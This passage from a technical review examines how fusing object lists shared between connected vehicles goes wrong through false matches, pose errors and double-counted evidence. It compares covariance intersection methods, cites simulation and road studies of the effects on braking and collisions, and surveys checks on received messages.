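None of these formulas can correct a false match, because they all assume both reports describe the same object. In case 2, the 3 m gate pairs the receiver's P with the sender's Q, which the heading error has moved to 2.63 m from P. An equal-weight average puts the fused car's centre 1.31 m to the left of P's, in the gap between the two real cars. The lane line is 1.75 m to the left of P's centre and the car is 1.8 m wide, so the fused box extends 0.46 m into the next lane.

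If both reports state a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the fused position has a stated standard deviation of 0.14 m. The real P is more than nine of these standard deviations from the fused position. Fusion also averages the velocities, so if the next lane carries oncoming traffic and both cars drive at 50 km/h, the result is a stationary car on the lane line.

If the program weights by uncertainty and C₂ includes the 1° heading uncertainty, but gating still uses plain distance, the sender gets about 5% of the weight. The fused car then sits about 0.1 m from P's centre. Q still disappears, but the error is no longer apparent from the fused position.

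### A shift that reaches every object

A common-mode error shifts objects in a fused list by different amounts. Suppose the sender's whole list is 0.87 m too far left and the receiver averages matched objects with equal weights. Objects that both vehicles see shift left by 0.44 m, objects that only the sender sees shift by the full 0.87 m, and objects that only the receiver sees do not move.

Distances between objects are therefore wrong in the fused list even though they were right in the sender's. For example, the pedestrian at the kerb is 2.5 m to the right of car P, and a van hides the pedestrian from the receiver. After fusion, P is 0.44 m too far left and the pedestrian 0.87 m, so they appear 2.07 m apart. The gap between the side of the car and the pedestrian shrinks from 1.3 m to less than 0.9 m.

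Giving the sender less weight keeps P in place but doesn't correct the pedestrian's position, which only the sender reported. Before fusing, the receiver could have used the 0.87 m difference between the two reports of P to correct the sender's whole list, as the registration methods do. Averaging the reports without this correction halves the visible error in P, the object for which that error matters least.

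Repeated messages make the pedestrian's estimated position look more accurate than it is. Suppose the sender correctly reports a standard deviation of 0.9 m, including its heading uncertainty. A Kalman filter that treats ten messages about a waiting pedestrian as independent measurements calculates a standard deviation of 0.28 m. The heading error has probably barely changed over the ten messages, so the estimated position is still off by about 0.87 m, three times the filter's standard deviation.

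### Counting the same evidence twice

If two reports have the same standard deviation σ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average has the variance

σ² (1 + ρ)/2

Averaging two position reports that each have a standard deviation of 1 m gives a standard deviation of 0.71 m if their errors are independent, 0.87 m if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1 m if the errors are identical. A program that assumes independence calculates 0.71 m in all three cases.

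Reports share errors for several reasons. For example, two trackers that assume constant speed will both place a braking car too far ahead. Relayed data is the worst case because the same measurement comes back looking like a new one. Shan, Cabani and Chafouk (2024) call this "data incest", and *Data Fusion with Split Covariance Intersection for Cooperative Perception* (Bonnifait, Lima and colleagues, 2021) describes reusing the same information as a main issue for the whole technology. Mohammadisarab and colleagues note that the objects in a message may already result from the sender's own fusion.

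Suppose cars A and B each measure a parked car's position only once, with a standard deviation of 1 m. They then take turns sending each other their current estimate, and each fuses the estimate it receives with its own as if the two were independent.

| Messages exchanged | Standard deviation that A states | A's real standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 2 | 0.58 m | 0.75 m |
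| 4 | 0.35 m | 0.73 m |
| 10 | 0.08 m | 0.73 m |

With only two measurements, no method can do better than 0.71 m. Ten messages take about five seconds under the European rule for parked cars.

The false confidence then causes matching errors. When A drives closer and measures the parked car again to within 0.2 m, a 95% Mahalanobis gate has a radius of only 0.53 m. The old estimate is usually further off than that, so the gate rejects about 78% of these true matches instead of the intended 5%, and each rejection leaves a duplicate.

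Vehicles can prevent the loop by sending only what their own sensors have detected and fusing the latest reports from scratch each time. This does not help against errors that the reports share for other reasons.

### Covariance intersection

If the receiver knew the covariance between the two errors, it could include it in the weights. The Bar-Shalom/Campo formulas do this, but vehicles that meet by chance have no record of what their estimates have in common. Covariance intersection (CI) does without that record:

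C⁻¹ = (1 − ω) C₁⁻¹ + ω C₂⁻¹

x = C ((1 − ω) C₁⁻¹x₁ + ω C₂⁻¹x₂)

Here ω is a number between 0 and 1, usually chosen to make C as small as possible. The two weights add up to one, so the formula never counts more than one full report's worth of evidence.

An estimate is consistent if its stated covariance is at least as large as its actual error covariance. Noack, Sijs and Hanebeck (2017), in *Inverse Covariance Intersection*, explain that covariance intersection (CI) keeps this property whatever the correlation between the input errors, if both inputs are consistent. They also cite proofs that no smaller bound would hold for every possible correlation.

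The drawback of covariance intersection (CI) is that the receiver gains little from additional reports. Fusing ten reports that each have a standard deviation of 1 m in every direction still gives a standard deviation of 1 m. If one of two reports is more precise in every direction, CI uses only that one. CI improves on the individual reports only when their uncertainties have different shapes, as with the two cameras. In that example, CI with ω = 0.5 gives the same pedestrian position as the formula for independent errors, but a standard deviation of 0.28 m instead of 0.20 m. This is also larger than the 0.2 m that each camera achieved alone in its more precise direction.

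Noack and colleagues propose a tighter alternative, inverse covariance intersection, for estimates whose errors are correlated because they contain common information:

C⁻¹ = C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − (ωC₁ + (1 − ω)C₂)⁻¹

The last term subtracts the most information that the two estimates could have in common.

| Stated standard deviation | Two reports of 1 m in every direction | Two cameras at right angles |
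|---|---|---|
| One report alone | 1.00 m | 0.20 m by 1.00 m |
| Independent errors assumed | 0.71 m | 0.196 m in both directions |
| Inverse covariance intersection | 1.00 m | 0.204 m in both directions |
| Covariance intersection | 1.00 m | 0.277 m in both directions |

Inverse covariance intersection loses almost no precision in the camera example, but its guarantee depends on how the correlation arose, which a receiver may not know.

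Split covariance intersection divides each covariance into a part S from errors that the two reports may share and a part N from errors known to be independent. It inflates only the S parts, which gives covariances of S₁/(1 − ω) + N₁ and S₂/ω + N₂, and then fuses the reports as if they were independent. If each report has a standard deviation of 1 m and half of its variance may be shared, the fused standard deviation is 0.87 m, which is exact if the possibly shared errors are identical. *Optimality of Split Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2023) and *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) study when this method gives the tightest safe bound.

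The split suits object lists because a sender's pose error is the obvious shared part. European messages have separate fields for the accuracy of the sender's own position and the accuracy of each object, so a receiver can make the split if the sender fills in both. The stated uncertainty for the waiting pedestrian would then never fall below the shared 0.87 m, however many messages arrive.

Information matrix fusion instead removes what the receiver has already used. The receiver stores each sender's last track, predicts it forward to the time of the new one and adds only the difference:

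C⁻¹ = C₀⁻¹ + (C₂⁻¹ − C₂′⁻¹)

C₀ is the covariance of the receiver's current estimate, C₂ is that of the new track, and C₂′ is that of the old track after prediction. The positions are combined in the same way. If the standard deviation of a sender's track of a parked car falls from 1.0 to 0.71 m, the track contains one new measurement with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the receiver adds only that measurement. When the sender changes its pseudonym and all its object IDs, the receiver can no longer match the new track to the old one. The method also cannot recognise information that arrived through a third vehicle. *Track-to-Track Fusion Using Split Covariance Intersection Filter-Information Matrix Filter* (2013) combines the method with split covariance intersection for the sensors of a single vehicle.

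All these methods need stated uncertainties that reflect the actual errors, and an understated uncertainty can cause a larger error with CI than with plain averaging. Suppose the receiver's standard deviation is 0.3 m, and the sender reports 0.2 m because it leaves out a heading error that has moved the object by 0.87 m. The independent formula gives the sender 69% of the weight, so the fused object is 0.60 m out of place. Because the sender's stated uncertainty is smaller in every direction, CI gives it all the weight, and the fused object is out of place by the full 0.87 m. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2022) warn that the uncertainties of received tracks can be larger than those of a vehicle's own sensors, or unknown.

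### Comparing the methods on standard messages

Few studies compare these formulas on the messages vehicles would actually receive. Castelino and colleagues tested five methods on Collective Perception Messages, using CARLA, a driving simulator, and Autoware, an open-source driving program. The methods were CI, inverse covariance intersection, information matrix fusion, and extended and unscented Kalman filters adapted to treat received tracks as measurements. The extended filter uses a straight-line approximation of the equations for a turning car, and the unscented filter passes a few sample points through the full equations. The researchers varied the vehicles' manoeuvres and the accuracy of the reports, and found trade-offs between the methods.

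In theory, when errors are independent and their stated uncertainties are accurate, a Kalman filter makes full use of every report, while CI wastes some of the information. With relayed data, the Kalman filter becomes overconfident. A simulation that gives each vehicle independent noise therefore favours the Kalman filters, and its ranking may not hold for real senders, whose errors persist. The unscented filter should help mainly in turns.

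### Feeding received objects into the detector

A receiver can also use the sender's list earlier, as an input to its own detector. In *Collective PV-RCNN*, Teufel, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2023) made several changes to a lidar detector. The most effective single change was to treat each received box as a proposal, a place where the detector examines its own laser points closely. They tested this on a simulated highway with three sending cars and no delay. The late fusion in the table matches boxes up to 2 m apart and averages them, weighted by confidence.

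| AP in per cent | At IoU 0.7 | At IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 34.3 | 74.2 |
| Late fusion | 74.1 | 91.9 |
| Received boxes as proposals | 69.6 | 84.1 |
| Best combination inside the detector | 79.0 | 89.3 |
| Best combination of detector changes and late fusion | 85.5 | 98.6 |

Checking proposals against the receiver's own points gives some protection from false reports, but it helps little with a fully hidden pedestrian, on whom the receiver has no points. This probably explains why late fusion added so much afterwards. However, the combined system uses every received box twice, so the two inputs to its average are no longer independent, and an error in the sender's list can enter both.

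That weakness did not show in this test because the messages were accurate. Teufel and colleagues trained the detector on the sending cars' recordings and tested it on the receiver's. The received boxes apparently came from the same recordings used for training, which would make them unusually accurate and explain why they helped the receiver so much.

Ostendorf, Reiher and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection*, tested how errors in the messages affect detection. They turned the true object boxes in the nuScenes dataset into messages, added noise, drew the objects on an overhead map and fed it to a neural network along with camera images. The network also received the standard deviation of the noise and learned how much weight to give the messages at each location. They measured its performance with the nuScenes detection score, which runs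 from 0 to 1 and combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed.

| Cameras plus messages | Exact messages | Strongest noise |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on exact messages | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Trained with low noise | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Trained with high noise | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Cameras alone | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The 0.90 mostly measures how well the network copies the true boxes it receives. The 0.02 is more informative, because a network trained only on perfect messages did far worse than one without messages. The network trained with low noise did much better, but under the strongest noise it still scored slightly below the cameras alone. Training with high noise kept the score above that of the cameras alone, but it reduced accuracy on exact messages more than training with low noise did.

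The strongest noise rotates the whole list with a standard deviation of 0.3 radians (17°), which moves an object 50 m away by about 15 m and is much harsher than real pose errors. In other respects the test is easy. The messages contain no false objects, and the stated standard deviation is always the true one, so the network is never tested with a sender that understates its error. Ostendorf and colleagues do reproduce a common-mode error by shifting all objects in a frame together, but they acknowledge that their model leaves out correlated failures and delays that change over time.

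Missing messages also lowered the network's score. A version trained with messages from every vehicle able to send them scored 0.69 when all of those vehicles sent messages and 0.34 when only a quarter did, which is lower than the score with cameras alone. It had probably learned to treat a missing message as evidence that no vehicle was there. Randomly removing a quarter of the messages during training raised the lower score to 0.44.

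## What association and registration errors do to driving

A driving program chooses a path and speed that avoid every object on its list, so an error in the list matters only if it changes the path or speed. A duplicate beside a car that the receiver would have avoided anyway does little harm, but one in an empty lane can cause an emergency stop.

### From wrong objects to wrong manoeuvres

A ghost object ahead makes the receiver brake or swerve unnecessarily. Suppose the receiver sees a car in the next lane, and the sender reports the same car from 100 m away with a heading error of 1°. The error shifts the sender's box sideways by 1.75 m, which is more than the 1.7 m gap between cars in adjacent lanes, so the box reaches into the receiver's path. If the gate rejects the match, the receiver has a ghost in its own lane. Braking for it endangers the car behind, because at 50 km/h a follower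 that brakes equally hard one second later needs a gap of at least 14 m to avoid a collision.

Smaller shifts can also change how a car brakes. In simulated tests of deliberate tampering, *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) found that shifts of up to 0.5 m caused needless braking on 9 of 12 clear roads and delayed necessary braking in 4 of 10 cases. An attacker picks the most harmful shift, so accidental errors of this size should cause these problems less often.

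A false match merges two road users into one object, so one of them is missing from the receiver's list. In case 2, where the receiver detects only P and the sender detects only Q in the next lane, a false match removes Q. The receiver may then pull out to overtake P and meet Q. Losing the warning about Q leaves it about as well off as a car that received no message. The outcome is worse if the receiver had detected Q itself, because the false match can then move or delete a car that was correctly on its list.

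*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found that when the car ahead vanished from a simulated vehicle's perception for more than 0.4 s, 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision. Braking began 0.6 s late on average, partly because the program treated the reappearing car as a new object.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared several kinds of error by feeding faulty object lists to Apollo, an open-source driving program, in a simulator. When Apollo followed another car, the length of the gaps in detection affected safety much more than the total share of time the car was detected. When a pedestrian crossed the road, position noise made little difference, but frequent loss of the pedestrian's track did, because Apollo could no longer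 estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. An association program that matches two entries in one message and separates them in the next could break tracks in the same way. The position noise result is weak evidence about real pose errors, because the simulated noise was independent at every moment and real pose errors are not.

A sideways displacement can make a road user appear in the wrong place relative to the car's path. Suppose the receiving car is 1.8 m wide and would hit a pedestrian standing 1 m to the right of its centre line. If a heading error shifts the pedestrian's reported position 0.87 m to the right, the program calculates a clear gap of 0.67 m and may drive on. The opposite shift can make another pedestrian, standing at the kerb, appear only 0.43 m from the car's side, and a cautious program slows down for someone who is not in the way.

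### A braking example

A lengthwise displacement changes the computed time to collision (the time until two road users meet if neither changes course or speed). Suppose a receiving car drives at 14 m/s (50 km/h) towards a stationary car that only the sender can see. The receiver's estimate of its own position is 300 ms old, so it places every received object 4.2 m too far ahead. When the stationary car is 30 m away, the receiver computes a time to collision of 2.4 s instead of 2.1 s.

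A car travelling at 14 m/s that can brake at 7 m/s² needs 14²/(2 × 7) = 14 m to stop. If its program brakes as late as possible while keeping a 2 m safety margin, it brakes when the estimated distance to the obstacle is 16 m.

| Error in the obstacle's position | True distance when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 m | Stops 2 m short |
| 2 m too far | 14 m | Stops at the bumper |
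| 3 m too far | 13 m | Hits it at 13 km/h |
| 4.2 m too far | 11.8 m | Hits it at 20 km/h |
| 4.2 m too near | 20.2 m | Stops 6.2 m short |

The impact speed in m/s is √(2 × 7 × shortfall), where the shortfall is the missing braking distance in metres. It rises steeply at first, so an error 1 m larger than the margin causes a 13 km/h collision. An equal error in the other direction only makes the car stop early.

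If the receiver sees the obstacle in time, it can avoid the collision by relying on its own measurement. If it instead averages its measured obstacle position with the received one, using equal weights, the error is still 2.1 m and the car hits the obstacle at about 4 km/h.

In *Scalable Edge-assisted Fusion and Path Prediction for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Landle, Isenberg and colleagues (2026) found in simulation a similarly sharp limit on how old detections can be. A car turned left across another vehicle's path, using perfect detections that arrived late. Nearly every run succeeded when the detections were up to 280 ms old, about half succeeded at 320 ms, and none did above 380 ms. The limit depends on speed and on the safety margins in the driving program. They estimate that at 28 m/s the detections can be only about 143 ms old.

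### Does more shared data make driving safer?

The argument that sharing makes driving safer rests on four premises:

- Hidden road users cause collisions that a car's own sensors cannot prevent.
- Shared lists reveal these road users early enough.
- The driving program responds correctly to the extra objects.
- Errors introduced by sharing do less harm than the warnings prevent.

Hidden road users are clearly dangerous, but the evidence leaves open how often they matter. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) removed the pedestrians from a simulated car's own sensors in 72 scenarios, and a driving program without shared information collided in 50 of them. However, these scenarios were built to be dangerous. *CoSel* also reports that, in the training data of V2Xverse, a test platform that uses the CARLA simulator, the car's own sensors could see 97.7% of the 7,158 road users or other causes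 that made the expert driver brake. If real traffic is similar, shared objects help only rarely, while ghosts and displaced boxes can affect ordinary driving at any time.

### Trials that revealed hidden road users

For demonstrations in Sydney, Shan, Narula and colleagues (2020, *Demonstrations of Cooperative Perception*) built a roadside unit with two cameras and a lidar that broadcast detected objects ten times a second in an early version of the European message. On a public road, a car with a human driver was about to turn into a side street when it received messages showing a pedestrian behind the corner building, seconds before its own sensors could see the pedestrian.

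In a second test with a real car, a person ran towards a pedestrian crossing in a closed area. The car drove itself and did not use its own sensors to detect pedestrians. It predicted the runner's path from the messages, began to brake before the runner reached the crossing, and stopped.

The car's speed was limited to 11 km/h in this test. Braking from that speed at 7 m/s² takes less than 0.7 m, so there was ample room for error. The roadside unit's position error for pedestrians was under 0.4 m. The planning software also received no object list from the car's own sensors, so the test could not produce a false match between two lists. It showed that a car can act on received objects, but it did not show that fusing them with the car's own detections is safe.

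The Sydney software accounted for position uncertainty in path planning by enlarging each road user to the region where they are 95% likely to be. Large uncertainties can therefore make a car stop needlessly. With a heading uncertainty of 1°, the region around a pedestrian 50 m from the sender extends about 2.1 m to each side. For the pedestrian at the kerb, it reaches within 0.4 m of the middle of the lane. If the receiver understated the uncertainty, the lane would look clear, but the car might miss a pedestrian who was in it.

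In *CooperDrive*, Qu, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Toyota equipped two minivans with lidar and radios and drove them at intersections where the receiving vehicle's view was blocked. The vehicles exchanged their poses and object lists, using about 90 kbit/s, and the chain from sensing to planning took 89 ms on average. The researchers used the same planning software with and without sharing.

| | Receiver alone | With shared objects |
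|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.05 s | 6.62 s |
| Braking needed to avoid a collision | 0.31 m/s² | 0.06 m/s² |
| Distance to the conflict zone | 2.01 m | 4.12 m |
| Planning steps that broke a safety rule | 18% | 2% |

This is the best evidence from real cars that object lists can improve driving. In the cases shown, the receiver saw the hazard earlier and could stop smoothly. But the test did not vary the registration error, and each vehicle corrected its position by matching lidar features to a map. Offline, on nuScenes recordings, this method reduced a position error of 2.3 m to 0.5 m and one of 5.6 m to 2.1 m. A remaining error of 2.1 m on the road would use up the whole margin in the braking example.

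*A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (Bolovinou, Hadjipavlis and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated position errors removed much of the benefit of cooperation. When positions were accurate, cooperation helped a car find more of the occupied space around it. With 2 m of position noise, increasing the number of cooperating vehicles from three to six no longer helped much. The study measured perception, not driving.

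### When no sender has a confident detection

Vehicles that share object lists cannot learn about a person none of them has detected. Landle and colleagues simulated three conflicts with a hidden vehicle: a left turn, a straight crossing and overtaking. They ran each one ten times with late fusion. A run succeeded if the car avoided a collision, did not brake for a ghost object and kept at least 60% of its target speed.

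Late fusion succeeded in only 4, 3 and 4 of 10 runs in the three conflicts, although its messages arrived on time. The researchers explain that no single detector was confident about the partly hidden vehicle. Their system combined neural-network features from several viewpoints and succeeded in 9 of 10 runs in each conflict. When nothing blocked the view and few vehicles were connected, both methods succeeded every time.

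The comparison may exaggerate the effect of the fusion method, because the late-fusion system used a different detector from the feature-sharing one. A better detector could have put the hidden vehicle on at least one list. The test also did not run the hidden-vehicle scenarios without sharing, so it does not show whether late fusion was better than no sharing.

### Turning better perception into better driving

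Extra objects help only if the driving program reacts to them. According to *CoVLM-Bench* (2026), tests on the driving benchmark MDrive showed that stronger cooperative perception does not necessarily improve planning. Li and colleagues offer an explanation for programs that learn from recorded driving. In the V2Xverse training data, the expert never braked for a road user ahead whom only the roadside unit could see, so a program has no example of that response to learn from.

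*CoSel* avoids the problem by leaving the trained driving program unchanged. The program proposes many paths and speeds using only the car's own sensors. A separate network predicts how all detected and reported objects will move, and the system chooses the safe option closest to the program's first choice. CoSel was tested on 85 simulated routes, using a driving score that combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The program alone scored 57.6. Safety checks on the car's own detections raised the score to 62.9, and adding the roadside unit's detections raised it another 7.8 points to 70.7. In the 72 scenarios with pedestrians, removing the pedestrians from the car's own sensor data raised collisions from 17 to 19 for CoSel, compared with 19 to 32 for CoDriving, an earlier cooperative system.

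*CoSel* is still vulnerable to faulty lists. It estimates the probability that an option is safe as

P = Π [(1 − eᵢ) + eᵢ × fᵢ]

Here eᵢ is the probability that object *i* exists, fᵢ is the probability that the option avoids it if it does, and Π multiplies over all objects. The formula treats objects as independent. Suppose a real car has a 20% chance of crossing the receiver's path, so P is 0.8. If a failed match leaves a duplicate with the same prediction, P falls to 0.8² = 0.64. The estimated risk rises from 20% to 36% although the traffic has not changed, and the receiver may slow down as a result.

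The system applies a stricter rule to walking pedestrians. As well as using the predicted paths, it assumes that each reported walking pedestrian certainly exists and will keep going at the same velocity. This protects real pedestrians, but a false report of someone walking into the road can force the car to stop.

### When cooperation spoils a correct perception

Guo and colleagues tested whether cooperative perception errors are associated with bad driving. They call an error misleading if the receiving vehicle's own perception was right and cooperation made it wrong, and miscorrected if the vehicle's own perception was wrong and cooperation failed to fix it. Both types include missing, misplaced and extra objects, which gives six error patterns.

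The researchers connected four cooperative systems to a driving program on V2Xverse, with roadside units as senders. They started from 32 routes and kept only those that the program completed without violations with perfect perception. The published collision rates are consistent with 19 remaining routes. They then repeated the test with message delays of 0.5 to 1 s, and separately with pose errors of up to 0.6 m in each direction and 0.6°. The table gives the driving score, followed by the number of routes with a collision.

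| | No interference | Delay | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 69.1 (7) | 69.1 (7) | 69.1 (7) |
| Late fusion | 78.9 (5) | 71.2 (7) | 74.3 (6) |
| Early fusion | 77.1 (5) | 72.9 (6) | 64.2 (8) |
| F-Cooper (intermediate fusion) | 75.9 (6) | 71.2 (6) | 62.5 (8) |
| V2X-ViT (intermediate fusion) | 81.0 (5) | 65.1 (8) | 77.2 (5) |

All four cooperative systems drove better than the receiver alone when messages were accurate and on time. With interference, all but late fusion drove worse than the receiver alone in at least one test. Late fusion held up here even though its AP had dropped sharply under pose noise in the study by Song and colleagues. The pose errors here were milder, and a detected box can fail a strict overlap test without changing the car's route. But the systems often differed by only one or two collisions, which could easily be chance.

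In Guo and colleagues' test of late fusion, a ghost count would have been a poor predictor of bad driving. In the last ten seconds of each route without interference, they counted an average of 13.5 new ghosts that the receiver alone would not have reported, and the number was the same on routes with and without a violation. Misplaced objects that cooperation failed to correct were more than three times as common on routes with a violation, at 37.2 compared with 11.6. Pose errors roughly doubled the number of new ghosts, but it was still similar on both kinds of route, at 29.1 and 27.0.

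A statistical model of all the systems gave a similar result. Without interference, each uncorrected misplacement raised the odds of a violation by 1.9%. With pose errors, each position that the receiver had right before cooperation made it wrong raised the odds by 16.9%. In one example collision, a pose error displaced a hidden pedestrian and the car failed to slow down in time.

These figures do not prove that the errors caused the violations. Busy junctions have more objects to misplace and more chances to collide, so errors and violations would rise together even if neither affected the other. There were also 18 tests, covering six error types under each of three conditions. At the 5% level, about one would appear significant by chance, and the result without interference was only just significant (p = 0.047).

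Another V2Xverse comparison suggests that late fusion can help a car travel further but lead it to break more rules. *Defer to Plan* (2026) reports that a late-fusion system completed 91% of its route on average, compared with 62% for TCP, a single-vehicle driving program. Its infraction score was worse, at 0.57 compared with 0.81, where 1 means no infractions. Part of the difference in infraction scores arises because a car that travels further has more opportunities to break a rule, and the two systems differ in more than their perception. Scores from separate studies are also hard to compare. CoDriving scored 77.2 in *Defer to Plan* and 59.1 in the tests by Li and colleagues, a larger difference than most of the gains either study reports.

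Few production cars, if any, broadcast object lists, so real accidents provide little evidence yet of how often association and registration errors cause harm. Most evidence of their effect on driving comes from simulators and a few supervised trials.

### Measures that weight errors by danger

The braking example shows why a box placed too far away is more dangerous than one placed too near. Ordinary IoU scores both errors equally, but the two measures used in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) score them differently.

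The first metric, USC, measures whether the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and whether the box's near side is at least as close to the car as the object's. In an earlier simulation by the same group, a detection score that included USC correlated at 0.93 with the collision rate, compared with 0.70 for mean average precision.

The second measure, EC-IoU, is a version of IoU that gives more weight to the parts of the real object nearest the car. The weight at each point is

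(distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α

where a larger α puts more emphasis on the near side. Suppose a 4.5 m car is centred 10 m ahead and α is 2. A predicted box that is 0.75 m too far away and one that is 0.75 m too near both have an IoU of 0.71. Their EC-IoU values are about 0.66 and 0.77, so a threshold of 0.7 rejects the more dangerous box and accepts the other.

Liao and colleagues applied EC-IoU to a cooperative system at an intersection near Munich, where a car received data from roadside cameras and lidar. The table shows how many points cooperation added to the average precision for objects relevant to the car.

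| Sensors | Gain with ordinary IoU | Gain with EC-IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 25.6 | 12.4 |
| Lidar | 10.5 | 0.7 |
| Both | 9.2 | 7.5 |

Cooperation still helped, but almost all of the gain disappeared with lidar alone. The cooperative system tended to place boxes slightly too far from the car. Because it fused features rather than object lists, the size of this effect may be different in late fusion. A similar error could still occur there if a sender fits a short box to the far end of a truck and leaves the near end uncovered.

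The group also estimated that cooperation could reduce collisions at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. This is weak evidence because the estimate multiplies the gain in detection score by an assumed slope, derived partly from random variation in yearly collision counts. That variation does not measure how collisions respond to better perception. With the gain for lidar alone, the same formula gives a reduction of only 0.25 collisions a year.

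Training with EC-IoU gave better evidence that the weighting is useful. In SparseDrive, which learns perception and planning together for a single car, it reduced the rate of planned collisions on nuScenes from 0.111% to 0.078%. The ordinary detection score fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a developer using only that score would have rejected the safer version.

Neither measure accounts for where the car is going. A parked car 10 m to the side gets the same weight as one 10 m ahead, although an error in the first car's position may never affect the route. Liao and colleagues suggest adding time to collision, road layout and the intentions of other road users. For fused lists, a useful test would run the driving program twice, once with the true objects and once with the fused ones, and compare the chosen paths and speeds. It would count a displaced box only when the error changed the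 car's path or speed.

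## Checking received objects before using them

A receiver on the road can check a message against its own detections, the sender's earlier messages and its own view of the road. Each of these can expose a bad registration or a false match, even though the receiver has no true positions to compare with the message.

### Differences between matched objects

The most direct check uses the residuals, the differences between the receiver's and sender's positions for matched objects. For a single detection, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends the chi-square gate on the Mahalanobis distance and allows down-weighting a detection outside the gate instead of rejecting it.

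The average residual over a whole message is a better test for a common-mode error than the residual of a single object. Suppose the sender's list is 0.4 m too far left, and the difference between two vehicles' detections has a standard deviation of 0.28 m in each direction. With one matched object, a 95% test detects the shift only about 23% of the time. With nine, the noise in the average is a third as large, and the detection rate rises to about 97%.

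Residuals also show when a sender understates its errors. If the stated uncertainties are right, the squared Mahalanobis distance of true pairs averages 2. The textbook's algorithm logs this distance, so a program could enlarge a sender's covariances when the average is too high. However, the average leaves out the pairs that the gate rejects. If the errors are three times as large as stated, the gate rejects most of the true pairs, and the average over the accepted pairs rises only from 1.7 to 2.8. The receiver should therefore count rejections as well.

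Matches can be wrong even when the residuals are small. A registration that shifts a queue of cars by one position passes the test, and so does any error that is small compared with the stated uncertainty.

### The number of matches

When the receiver shifts a list to fit one matched pair, the two positions in that pair coincide even if the match is wrong. A useful test therefore needs more pairs than the registration used. In FreeAlign, Lei and colleagues apply a simple version of this rule by discarding messages with too few common objects.

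Requiring a minimum number of matched objects catches chance alignments between small groups of objects. It misses the error in the queue, where the wrong alignment produces many matches. It also rejects good messages, since 38% of the messages in V2X-Seq contain no matched object. A fairer measure is the share of objects that match among those both vehicles should be able to see. For example, three matches out of three are reassuring, while three out of eight suggest that the received list is in the wrong place.

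### Agreement over successive messages

The filter that Sun and colleagues use to track the shared shift could also serve as a check. After ten messages without matches, its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.33 m. If the next message has four true pairs, their average shift should fall within 1.1 m of the estimate 95% of the time, so a jump of 2 m suggests wrong pairs or a sudden change in one vehicle's pose. In their tests, shifting the received boxes by the estimate before matching them did not help, perhaps because a wrong estimate then leads to matches that confirm it.

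False matches also tend to become less consistent over time when the two objects move differently. In one example in *CoAnchor* (2026), the wrong pair had the worst consistency over time of all the matched pairs. But matches look equally consistent in every message if a stationary queue is matched one car off or the heading error is steady.

*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) adds up unmatched reports and omissions for each sender and object, and examines the sender more closely when the sum passes a threshold. It takes new evidence only from objects within a set distance of a cooperating vehicle, because distant detections cause too many false alarms. The delay before the closer examination depends on how often the object is reported. If it takes four reports to pass the threshold, a sender that reports an object ten times a second reaches it 0.3 s after the first report.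 A parked car is reported only once a second, so the fourth report comes 3 s after the first, and a receiver driving at 50 km/h travels 42 m in that time.

### Objects on road that the receiver sees to be empty

If the sender's list is one car too far forward, its last car lands beyond the end of the real queue. If the receiver can see that this part of the road is empty, it can detect the error.

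*Beyond Line of Sight* (Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues, 2026) reveals contradictions between vehicles' observations by dividing the road into cells and estimating the probability that each is occupied. Suppose every vehicle classifies a cell correctly 90% of the time. A sender's report of a car in the cell raises the probability from 50% to 90%. If the receiver sees the cell as empty, the probability returns to 50%, which marks the cell as uncertain. If the receiver cannot see the cell, the probability stays at 90%, so this check cannot test reports of hidden objects, which are what make sharing useful.

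They also propose checking whether an object would be visible from the sender's reported position, and whether other vehicles see the sender there. The second check tests the sender's position well, but it misses heading errors, which rotate the positions of the objects the sender reports without changing the sender's own position. Their experiments measure perception and do not test how many errors these checks catch.

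Redmill and Srinivasan (2025) tested a way to check received objects in *Misbehavior Detection in Uncertainty Aware Object Level Cooperative Perception for Motion Planning*. Their Ohio State University report, funded by the US Department of Transportation, covers both faulty and falsified messages. Each sender transmits its detected objects and the outline of the road it sees as empty. The receiver compares the senders' messages with one another and then with its own view. A sender's trust score falls if a received box lies mostly on road that the receiver sees as empty and none of the receiver's own detections is close by. Scores start at 0.7 and cannot rise above 0.9, and the receiver permanently excludes a sender whose score drops below 0.5.

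In a simulated T-junction, one sender reported a vehicle that did not exist. The program detected the first contradiction about 6.3 s into the run and excluded the sender at about 7 s. Detecting the contradiction depended on another connected car with a view of the reported position. With an exclusion threshold of 0.3, the faulty sender's score recovered for a while because a real vehicle blocked that car's view. Detection errors in busier traffic also lowered the scores of senders that were not faulty.

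The check was less effective at detecting a wrong pose. Position errors below 0.4 m combined with heading errors below 10° usually passed, and a heading error alone was not enough to identify a faulty sender. Heading errors are among the most damaging registration errors, because a 10° error moves an object 50 m away by 8.7 m. Redmill and Srinivasan nevertheless call the resulting shifts minor.

For position errors, the check may be too strict for real traffic. The Volkswagens that Bauder and colleagues measured had median errors of 0.64 to 2.46 m along the car's length, so a limit near 0.4 m could exclude many senders whose object lists registration would have corrected. The receiver should therefore apply the check after registration. It also has to consider errors in its own pose, which would displace every sender's objects. If all senders' objects show the same shift relative to the receiver's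 own detections, the receiver's pose is the most likely cause.

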